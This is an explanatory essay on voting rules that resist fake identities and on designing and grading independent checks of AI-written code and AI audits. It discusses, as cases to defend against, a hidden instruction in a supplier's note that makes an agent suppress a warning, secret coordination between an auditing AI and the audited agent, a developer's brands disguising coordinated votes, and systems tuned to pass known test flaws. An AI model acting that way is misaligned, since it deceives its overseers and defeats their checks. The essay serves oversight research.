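Economists call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part under additional names. This requirement is hard to meet. Yokoo (2010) notes that honest bidding is normally every bidder's best strategy in one well-known type of auction, but that it no longer is once bidders can submit bids under false names.

For voting, Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out exactly which rules are possible. Voters rank a fixed list of options without ties, and the rule may use chance to pick the winner. The theorem covers rules that meet four conditions:

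- The rule is anonymous, so the result depends on the votes and not on who cast them.
- The rule is neutral, so it treats all options alike.
- No voter ever does better by staying away.
- No voter ever does better by casting extra votes, whether or not these match the first.

Every rule that meets these conditions works the same way. With some fixed probability, it ignores the votes and picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random. If there is at least one vote and every vote ranks the same option higher, that option wins. If the voters disagree at all, the rule flips a fair coin.

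If there are only two options, A and B, and each has one vote, neutrality requires a 50% chance for each. A second vote for A can't raise A's chance, because then A's supporter would cast it under another name. It can't lower A's chance, because then an honest second supporter would do better not to vote. So A's chance stays at 50% however many votes it gets, and the same argument applies to extra votes for B. Wagman and Conitzer (2008) point out in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* that even a vote of 100 to 1 ends in a coin flip.

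With more than two options, an option that every voter ranks first can still lose. It wins only if the rule draws it as one of the two, which happens with probability 2/m when there are m options. A unanimous favourite therefore wins at most 20% of the time among ten options and at most two-thirds of the time among three. With three options, a single voter who ranks it last reduces its chance to one-third, the same as if nobody had voted.

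A more useful rule requires giving up one of the conditions. For code review, neutrality is the easiest to give up, because a company has no reason to treat approving a change and blocking it alike. The company could require at least one approval and no objections before a change goes live. Extra approvals can't cancel an objection and extra objections change nothing, so a developer with 60 instances has no more power than a developer with one, and the company doesn't need to know who is behind each vote. But anyone admitted to the panel, including a rival who wants to delay a release, can block any change. The company can limit this by accepting only objections that an engineer can reproduce, though it will then miss real faults that are hard to demonstrate.

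### Charging for extra votes

Wagman and Conitzer drop the assumption that extra votes are free. In their model, each voter gains 1 if the preferred of two options wins, casts one vote for free and pays c for each further vote. If every vote is for the same option, that option wins. Otherwise, the best rule that gives nobody a reason to cast extra votes lets the leading option win with probability:

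min{1, ½ + c × lead}

An option's chance of winning depends on its lead, which is the difference between the two vote totals. Each extra vote raises that chance by at most c, the cost of a vote, so buying one never yields a net gain. If c is 0.15, an option that leads by 3 votes to 1 wins 80% of the time. If voters' preferences are independent, close results become rare as the number of voters grows, and the majority's preferred option almost always wins.

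When there are only a few voters, the rule needs a very high price to work well. If the result is worth $1 million to each developer and registering another brand costs $1,000, c is 0.001. A lead of one vote then gives a 50.1% chance of winning, and only a lead of 500 makes victory certain, so a vote among three developers is practically a coin flip. Ordinary majority voting becomes safe only when c reaches one half. In a two-to-one vote, the losing developer needs two more votes to win, so these must cost it at least $1 million in total, or $500,000 each.

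The first vote is free in this model because Wagman and Conitzer assume that everyone already has an account for other reasons. A platform that can't tell a developer's first registration from its third would have to charge for all of them, and a small developer might be unable to afford even one.

Voters who want the same result can also share the cost of extra votes. Suppose an extra vote costs c = 0.15 and the vote is tied at two on each side. If the two voters on one side each buy another vote, their chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, so each gains 0.30 at a cost of 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that also prevents this, but it responds much less to the votes. When c is 0.1 and between a third and two-thirds of a large population supports each option, the rule picks the less popular option at least 40% of the time.

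### Counting lineages or principals

The platform could instead give up anonymity and find out who is behind each vote. One approach is to give each lineage one vote. The first developer's three brands would then share one vote, since they all run the same model. But if the second and third developers had both fine-tuned the same open-weight model, these two competitors would also share one vote. A developer that could afford to train two models from scratch would get two votes.

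Counting lineages makes more sense when a panel is trying to establish a fact, because models with the same lineage tend to make the same mistakes. When the vote is about how to divide costs, the platform should count principals, because each party with its own interests should have a say. Many votes involve both facts and interests. For example, developers voting on whether a model is safe to release may disagree about the risk, but they may also want to hold back a competitor.

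Somebody has to establish that principals are distinct before counting them. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate the attack. It adds that checking that each participant is unique usually takes manual or in-person work, and that the authority must also find and cancel stolen identities. Companies are harder to check than people in one respect, because a company can own other companies. The authority would need rules for subsidiaries and for two developers with the same large investor.

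The authority may not have to check every vote. In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer (2007) studies systems that collect the votes first, check whether the votes in selected groups came from different voters, and discard some if they didn't. In a vote of three to two, it could be enough to check the three winning votes, because any duplicates on the losing side didn't change the result.

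A quorum can also require support from several origins. Suppose a motion needs a majority of the agents and the support of at least two developers. The first developer, with 60 of the 100 agents, can no longer pass a motion alone. The other two can't pass one without it either, because they have only 40 agents between them. The rule therefore protects the small developers from new measures but lets the first block changes to old ones. The first may also try to buy a small developer's consent.

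The book *Plurality* describes similar rules in federal systems, which give regions, religions or ethnic groups a status beyond their share of the population. Such groups are hard to invent just before a vote, but a developer can easily create a new brand. The first developer could meet the quorum by itself if it divided its 60 agents among three brands and the platform counted each brand as a developer.

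Fault-tolerant computer systems are also weaker when one participant can create several identities. Jaffe, Malkhi and Pavlov note in *Limiting Duplicate Identities in Distributed Systems* that many of these systems rely on the share of corrupt participants staying below a limit, often one-third. Douceur calculates that if each attacker can obtain g identities, a system that withstands a fraction φ of bad identities withstands only a fraction φ/g of bad participants. With three identities per attacker, a limit of one-third becomes one-ninth.

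### Discounting voters who agree

If the platform can't find out who owns each brand, it could look at how the brands vote. The first developer's three brands always vote the same way, so a rule could reduce their weight until together they count as one voter.

This idea comes partly from quadratic funding, a method of adding public money to private donations. The standard formula gives a project the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If one donor gives $100, the project receives $100, none of it public money. If the same donor pretends to be 100 people who give $1 each, the project receives $10,000.

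Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023) argue in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* that the problem goes beyond fake identities. The proof that quadratic funding gives the best result assumes that donors are isolated and care only about themselves, so it fails even for real people with ordinary social ties. They propose giving a project more money if its supporters come from different social groups. Two earlier discounts they examined, pairwise discounting and cluster match, do not meet their definition of resistance to collusion. Under a third, offset match, a donation may not increase the project's funding at all. Their own connection-oriented cluster match meets several definitions of resistance to collusion. Miller reports in *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design* that a connection-oriented version of quadratic funding has directed $2.9 million on the crowdfunding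 platform Gitcoin since 2023.

These discounts depend on knowing how people are connected. A platform that has only its members' past votes has to guess at the connections from how often members agree, and it can easily guess wrong, because unconnected voters may also agree when they are all correct.

Suppose three models from unrelated developers judge whether code changes are correct. Two are each right 95% of the time and the third 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The two good models agree with each other on 90.5% of changes, while each agrees with the poor one on 59%. A voting rule that treats frequent agreement as a sign of common control might give the good models half a vote each and the poor one a full vote. With those weights, and a coin flip to break ties, the panel is right 78% of the time, compared with 96% for a simple majority and 95% for either good model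 alone.

The company could avoid this mistake by discounting only the agreement that accuracy doesn't explain, as Goel and colleagues do in their measure of similarity. The two good models agree no more often than their accuracy predicts, so their votes would not be discounted. But to measure accuracy, the company must know the right answers to enough past cases, and a vote about interests has no right answers. If the two small developers usually vote together because the first keeps proposing to shift costs onto them, a discount for agreement would weaken them just when they need each other's support. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that there is no mathematical difference between "good" natural coordination and "bad" planned coordination.

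The first developer can also hide its control of its brands. If it cares about only one motion in five, its brands could vote together on those and at random on the rest. Any two of them would then agree on 60% of all motions, slightly more than the 50% expected of two voters who always chose at random, yet the developer would control all three votes on the motions it cares about.

### Votes for minds that can be copied

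Reducing the weight of a reviewer's copies harms nobody if the copies are only tools for finding bugs. It would be more serious if AI systems had interests that counted morally. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider a future in which some do. Such minds could reproduce as fast as someone could pay for hardware, and would soon outnumber humans. Ordinary democratic principles would then entitle them to political control, including over property rights and welfare payments.

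Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if humans could make exact duplicates of themselves. They expect countries would change their constitutions so that elections didn't depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones". For instance, a person who made copies might have to share one vote with them. With nine copies, the person and each copy would have a tenth of a vote, so nobody could gain voting power by copying. They argue that if we would accept such a rule for humans, it may also be acceptable for digital minds.

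In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) say that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They also suggest that two minds which differ only in how they came into existence have the same moral status. They don't think this always requires equal treatment, and say that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to make producing them less attractive.

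A shared vote is a problem because the copies didn't choose to be created and may come to want different things from their creator and from each other. A million copies with one vote between them would have almost no political means of protecting their interests. Bostrom and Shulman themselves worry that copies of an unusually compliant mind could become an enormous exploited underclass.

Rules on creating new minds let every existing mind keep a full vote, but they are difficult to enforce. Bostrom and Shulman say that society would need to be able to govern what happens on any computer capable of running such minds, including by monitoring private computers. If someone evaded the rules and made copies, society would still have to decide whether the copies could vote.

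Shulman and Bostrom also suggest protecting humans by creating a supermajority of digital minds that want to preserve humans' rights. Humans would then be the party creating the voters. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that it may be wrong to engineer minds to consent to an arrangement, and compare this with genetically engineering children to have particular dispositions.

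## Designing and grading checks that account for shared origin

A voting rule can stop a developer from gaining power by starting more copies, but it can't help the copies notice a fault they all overlook. To catch such a fault, a company needs a check that has less in common with the author. Ghanem lists six things that an author and a reviewer can share. The table applies the list to an AI author and shows what three kinds of reviewer share with it.

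| What they can share | Fresh copy of the author | Another developer's model | Deterministic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | All of it | Much of it | None |
| Base model and weights | All | Usually none | None |
| Training procedure and developer | All | None | None |
| Tools, prompts and retrieved documents | Whatever the company reuses | Whatever the company reuses | The data it reads |
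| Method of checking | Learned judgement | Learned judgement | Nothing |
| Standard for the work | Same | Same | Same |

All three compare the work with the same standard, so none of them would catch the mistaken thirty-minute limit in the login request.

### A fresh context and new evidence

Review by a fresh copy takes one more run of the model. The copy doesn't see the author's conversation, so it can catch slips and assumptions that the author stopped questioning. It also doesn't see the reasons for the author's choices, so it may object to deliberate ones. It will still miss any fault that comes from a false belief in their shared weights.

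If a company uses several copies of one model, it should hide their verdicts from each other. Song describes an earlier pilot in which instances of one model served as worker, verifier and director. The later instances could see the earlier ones' conclusions and merely confirmed them.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how many errors get past a fresh copy. Six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged its own answers in a fresh context. On average they accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Having the model answer again without seeing its first answer helped little, because in 79.0% of cases it repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it.

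Jin and colleagues got better results by asking a narrower question. When the second answer differed from the first, they used the difference to choose a visible detail that would show which was right. A fresh copy then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This corrected only 23.9% of the wrong acceptances (2,809) and overturned 12.1% of the right ones (1,064).

Repeating the ordinary review achieved even less. Over five rounds of revising their answers using their own verdicts, the models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the question set. Between 67% and 96% ended up wrong and accepted.

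A company could use the narrower kind of question on the login change. It could have a copy run the library function and report the hour it returns, rather than asking the copy whether the code is correct, and it would not mention what the author expected. The result would not depend on what the model believes about time zones. The company would need a safe place to run the code, and to check for other faults it would have to give the reviewer documents such as the customer's contract. Somebody would also have to think to look for this new evidence.

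### A model from another developer

A reviewing model from a different developer can catch faults that come from the first developer's training, but it will miss those that come from public code both models learned from. Ghanem cites Nogueira and colleagues, who tested programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Combining five models by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the prompt, so a company should test particular combinations rather than assume that models from different developers will fail independently.

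The available outside model may be a weaker reviewer. In Song's experiment, the cheapest outside model scored no higher than a fresh copy of Claude. A weak reviewer can still be useful if it catches what the first reviewer misses, but its false alarms take up engineers' time. Suppose it wrongly objects to 10% of the 900 correct changes a company makes in a week and finds three bugs the first reviewer missed. Engineers then examine 30 false objections for every extra bug.

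Using an outside developer's model also means sharing confidential code with that developer, and a good review may require contracts and internal documents too. Many companies already trust outside suppliers with such material, but an AI developer would be sending its work to a competitor, which might learn how the next model is trained. Sending only the changed lines would reveal less, but many bugs are visible only in the surrounding code. The company could run an open-weight model on its own machines instead, if it can find one that reviews well enough.

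### Tests, analysers and proofs

A deterministic check does not inherit a model's beliefs. For example, a tool that monitors a running program for memory errors responds to what the program does, even if the code looks normal. Ghanem also gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel mathematically proven to meet its specification. The proof still depends on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the start-up code, and it can't show that the specification is right.

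These tools have limited coverage. An analyser finds only the kinds of fault its makers designed it to find. A fuzzer, which feeds a program unusual inputs, finds crashes but not quiet leaks of data. Neither is likely to detect that the login code gives a customer access to the wrong account, unless someone has written a rule about who may see which data.

Tests also continue to protect the code after the review is over. In Zietsman's example, an agent tidying old code removes a condition that looks unnecessary. If a test covers that condition, the test fails immediately, whatever the agent intended.

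A company that has one model write all its tests may get the same gaps each time. Zietsman cites a 2025 study in which errors in model-written checks clustered tightly, while people's errors varied widely. Zietsman recommends writing specifications first, testing everything that tests can cover, and using AI reviewers for the rest, such as whether the code's overall structure makes sense.

A deterministic check can still share a source of error with the system it examines. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that if both read their records through the same connection, a fault in that connection affects both. If the same engineer configured the agent and wrote the check, that engineer's misunderstanding can also affect both.

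### A person who owns the specification

Somebody has to decide what the login code should do, and that person can correct the thirty-minute limit. Ghanem argues that people should keep authority over the specification, responsibility for the results and the power to stop the system. The power to stop it must not depend on the model, because an attacker who has corrupted the model has also corrupted every check that runs on it. None of this requires a person to approve each change. The owner of the specification can also misread the contract, however, and won't find coding bugs by reading requirements.

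Companies may also want people to review the code itself. Ghanem argues that people and models learn by different processes from different material, so a person should miss the same errors as a model less often than another model would. As evidence, Ghanem cites studies of images altered to fool AI classifiers. Such images can defeat other classifiers completely, but they influence people only under severe time limits, and then much less. People also share blind spots with each other, as Knight and Leveson found with 27 programs, but Ghanem replies that a check depends on whether the reviewer misses the same errors as the code's author, not on whether other people would miss them too.

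That is only indirect evidence about code review. A programmer who learned about the library from the same misleading tutorial as the model would approve the time-zone bug too. Ghanem accepts that a company has to measure how independent a person is from a machine, just as it would for another model.

An engineer can lose independence by reading the AI reviewer's report first. Suppose the AI misses 10% of bugs and an engineer working alone misses 20%. If their misses are independent, 2% of bugs escape both. Now suppose the engineer reads the AI's report first and, when it lists no defects, properly examines only one change in four. The engineer then catches 20% of the bugs the AI missed instead of 80%, and 8% of all bugs escape.

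The company might not notice, because the engineer's record would improve. By confirming every bug the AI reported, the engineer would appear to catch 92% of all bugs, compared with 80% when working alone.

Studies of people working with AI suggest that this danger is real. Ghanem cites Perry and colleagues, whose participants wrote less secure code with an AI assistant but were more likely to believe it was secure. Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied on an AI less when they had to form a judgement before seeing its answer. Ghanem considers these studies indirect support and the effect on code review a hypothesis that still needs a direct test.

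A company can protect the engineer's independence by having the engineer record a verdict before seeing the AI's. It can also plant known bugs in the work to keep engineers alert and to measure how many they catch. Ghanem warns that an engineer who never overrules a machine that sometimes makes mistakes is not really reviewing its work.

The main drawback is that engineers who must approve hundreds of changes a day may stop reading them carefully. Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts, too, become complacent about reliable machines. Ghanem expects that at high volume, carefully auditing a sample would catch more faults than approving every change, but this is also untested. Sampling would suit changes that the company can quickly reverse, but not a change to the login rules that could expose customers' data before anyone notices.

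### Measuring the independence of a pair

To find out whether a particular reviewer is independent of a particular author, a company can use the ratio described earlier, which Ghanem calls the coincident-failure ratio:

coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the author's flaws / miss rate on flaws planted by others

Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of the author's flaws and 15% of the flaws that others planted. The ratio is 2, so the author's flaws escape twice as often as they would if the reviewer's errors were independent of the author's. If the author introduces a flaw in 20% of its tasks, 6% of tasks will end with an undetected flaw, but a company that has tested the reviewer only on planted flaws will expect 3%.

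To choose between reviewers, the company should compare their miss rates on the author's own flaws rather than their ratios. A reviewer that misses half of both kinds of flaw has a ratio of 1, the value for independence, but it lets through more of the author's flaws than the reviewer with a ratio of 2. The ratio measures how far a test on other people's bugs would overstate a reviewer's value.

The planted flaws must come from a source unrelated to the author, so a copy of the author's model should not create them. They should cover every kind of fault the company cares about. Each kind should have its own ratio, because a reviewer may be independent of the author on memory errors but not on access rules. Ghanem also calls for matching samples of sound code, to measure how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

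The company also has to find the author's flaws without the reviewer's help. If its list contains only bugs that earlier copies of the reviewer found, it will leave out the bugs that all the copies miss, and the ratio will look too good. A better list would use bugs found through tests, customer complaints or a person's careful reading.

Planted flaws can contain clues. Amazon Q found the bug about the gas industry's day in all five attempts, but in only two of five after Zietsman removed an unused line of code that hinted at it. Gemini's tool had opened the files containing the specifications, so Zietsman reran it without access to them. Ghanem recommends keeping the test flaws secret and replacing them regularly, since anyone who knows them can tune a system to pass.

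With only 40 flaws of each kind, miss rates of 30% and 15% give a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of roughly 0.8 to 4.8, which includes 1, so the pair could still be independent. With 400 of each and the same miss rates, the interval narrows to about 1.5 to 2.6. The company must also repeat the measurement whenever either model changes.

A ratio above 1 does not prove that shared origin is the cause, because the author makes more mistakes on difficult tasks, where any reviewer might miss more flaws too. The company can test this by giving the same flaws to a reviewer from another developer. If that reviewer also misses the author's flaws at twice the rate of the planted ones, the author's flaws are probably harder to find. If it misses 18% of the author's flaws and 15% of the planted ones, a ratio of 1.2, shared origin probably explains most of the original result.

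Jin and colleagues made a larger comparison of this kind. Each of their six models judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. Even after the analysis adjusted for some judges accepting more answers than others and some models' errors being easier to accept, every model was more likely to accept its own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those odds, a judge that accepts 60% of comparable errors from other models would accept about 78% to 93% of its own.

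A model that misreads an image the same way twice would produce this effect without any preference for its own wording. The experiment covered only small models and medical images, so the size of the effect may differ for code.

### A grade for audits

The coincident-failure ratio describes one author and one reviewer. A customer or regulator who receives an audit report also needs to know who controlled the auditor and whether anyone could have altered the records. Ghanem and Al-Bander score an audit from 0 to 3 on each of these questions and on how much of its technical components (its "substrate") the auditor shares with the audited system.

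| Score | Principal: who controls the auditor | Substrate: what the two systems share | Evidence: who could alter the records unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, prompts, tools and hosting | The agent, which supplies its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different model version | The operator or provider, which keeps the logs |
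| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only by inventing records before logging them |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who can enforce access | No learned component | Only someone who compromises the secure hardware |

An evidence score of 3 requires attested records, meaning that secure hardware certifies which program produced them. The audit's grade is the lowest of its three scores. A named person must sign the audit's conclusion, even if AI systems gathered all the evidence.

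Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the grade to an agent that compares a company's orders, invoices and delivery receipts and reports mismatches. In one case, the company's internal audit team has a second agent from the same model family repeat the work, using logs that the provider controls. This audit scores 1 for principal, 0 for substrate and 1 for evidence, so its grade is 0, the same as if the agent had audited itself.

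In another case, the company pays an outside firm, which uses a different developer's model and a fixed set of matching rules. The records are attested. This audit scores 2, 3 and 3, for a grade of 2. For the grade to reach 3, a regulator or another third party would have to appoint and pay the auditor.

They then calculate the share of the agent's missed faults that each audit would find and report. They consider four kinds of fault. In one, a malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note makes the agent suppress a warning. The internal audit finds and reports 5.9% of these faults, and the external audit 77.3%. The other three kinds are a duplicate invoice with a changed payee, an operator rewriting the log, and secret coordination between auditor and agent. The table adds four other audits, and its last column gives each audit's rate for the kind of fault it handles worst.

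| Audit | Scores (principal, substrate, evidence) | Grade | Hidden instruction | Worst fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 5.9% | 0% |
| Outside firm, different model and rules, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident records | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different model and rules, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% | 51.6% |
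| Regulator's auditor, different model and rules, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 85.9% | 0% |
| Proposed minimum for high-risk systems | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% | 45.8% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated these figures from inputs they chose, not from measurements of real audits. They assumed that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses share a cause with the agent's, which in the common-shock model means the auditor catches only 9.9% of the faults the agent missed. They also assumed that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, so only 5.9% of those faults are both caught and reported. Other plausible values for these assumptions give results from 2.0% to 15.7%.

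The 77.3% is even less certain. It depends on the assumption that only 5% of the outside auditor's misses share a cause with the agent's, a figure from the safety standard for programmable electronics. If the outside auditor's models are only about as independent as the nine judges in Kohli's experiment, the rate falls to 45.8%. The internal audit's 0% follows from the assumption that nobody can detect a rewritten log when the provider's logs are the only evidence, so it does not depend on these numbers.

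### Whether the lowest score should decide

Ghanem and Al-Bander defend using the lowest score as the grade, arguing that anyone who wants an undeserved clean report needs to exploit only one weakness. The regulator's auditor in the table, for example, has an average score of 2.3 but can't detect a rewritten log, so its grade of 1 is a better warning than the average.

Grading an audit by its lowest score fails for the internal team with a different model. Its audit gets a 1, yet it finds more in the model than the proposed high-risk minimum, which gets a 2. The lowest score is a fair summary only if a 1 for principal is as serious a weakness as a 1 for substrate, and nothing in the scoring ensures this. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge the problem and describe their minimum scores as placeholders.

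They also tested the rule on all 64 possible combinations of scores and compared it with four other ways of combining them, after putting each rule's grades and the worst-case detection rates on a common scale. The table includes two of the four, averaging and multiplying the scores.

| Way of combining the scores | Gives too much credit | Gives too little credit |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 26.6% of combinations | 23.4% |
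| Average | 92.2% | 4.7% |
| Product | 15.6% | 34.4% |

These results are a good reason not to average the scores, but a weaker reason to use the lowest one, since multiplying them ranked the audits slightly better. That is unsurprising, because the model multiplies the chance of catching a fault by the chance of reporting it. Among audits with a grade of 1, worst-case detection ranged from 0% to 51.6%, so Ghanem and Al-Bander require auditors to publish all three scores, which is more useful to a reader than the grade alone.

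The ranking also depends on which faults are on the list. If the list includes the provider inventing records before logging them, the proposed high-risk minimum has a worst-case detection rate of zero, because no audit with an evidence score below 3 can detect that fault.

### When a developer withholds the lineage

To give a substrate score, a grader has to know which models, tools and safeguards each side used. If either side withholds this, Ghanem and Al-Bander cap the score at 1, on the principle that "unknown is not independent". Knowing who developed the models is not enough, because the Google and Writer models made nearly identical errors. Research categories can also hide a common origin. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) counts a base Llama 3 model and a version with further training as different families when it compares verifiers.

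The cap can penalise an auditor whose model is unrelated to the agent's, because the audit can't get a grade above 1 if the developer of the auditor's model won't reveal the model's lineage. Ghanem and Al-Bander expect vendors to object, but consider the cap a cautious default.

In another respect, the cap is too generous. An auditor that uses the agent's own model and discloses this gets a 0, but one that conceals it could get a 1. In the model, a 0 corresponds to catching 9.9% of the agent's missed faults and a 1 to catching 29.0%, so the auditor gains credit by concealing its lineage. Scoring all undisclosed lineage as 0 would remove this advantage, but it would penalise unrelated models with undisclosed lineage even more.

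Disclosure must also cover what actually ran. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a case that Taiko Toeda documented, in which a package of safeguards silently failed to load most of its rules. An inventory with the package's correct name and version could still have misled the auditor.

### Outside criticism and use

Toeda analysed the case where a second check adds only false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 code changes are faulty, and a first check approves 10 of those and all 900 sound ones. About 1.10% of the approved changes are then faulty. If a copy repeats the check, misses the same 10 faults and wrongly rejects 45 sound changes, the faulty share rises to 1.16% because only sound changes were removed. Ghanem and Al-Bander's model does not penalise this, and they name false findings as the next thing to add.

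Ghanem and Al-Bander report one outside use of the grade, by Certisyn, a company that provides verification services. Joel Hillier of Certisyn applied the grade to the company's records of 3,413 public internet addresses and gave the company 2 for both principal and evidence. As Ghanem and Al-Bander note, a company that grades itself scores 0 for principal on that judgement. Certisyn also has a commercial interest, because it has declared patent claims on verification protocols that Hillier proposed as internet standards.

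Hillier's work still exposed a gap in the grade. Certisyn had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of what they returned. For 74 of them, it had stopped reading at exactly the software's limit of about 8.4 million bytes. Such a record can be signed, attested and impossible to alter, yet cover only the beginning of a file. Ghanem and Al-Bander now require each important record to state whether the reading finished, what it was meant to cover and what it left out.

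Neither Toeda nor Hillier tested the grade on AI agents auditing other agents. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose planting faults in working agents and having auditors with each substrate score look for them. They would then check whether the score predicts how often auditor and agent miss the same fault. They would include panels of three or more copies to look for faults that every copy misses.
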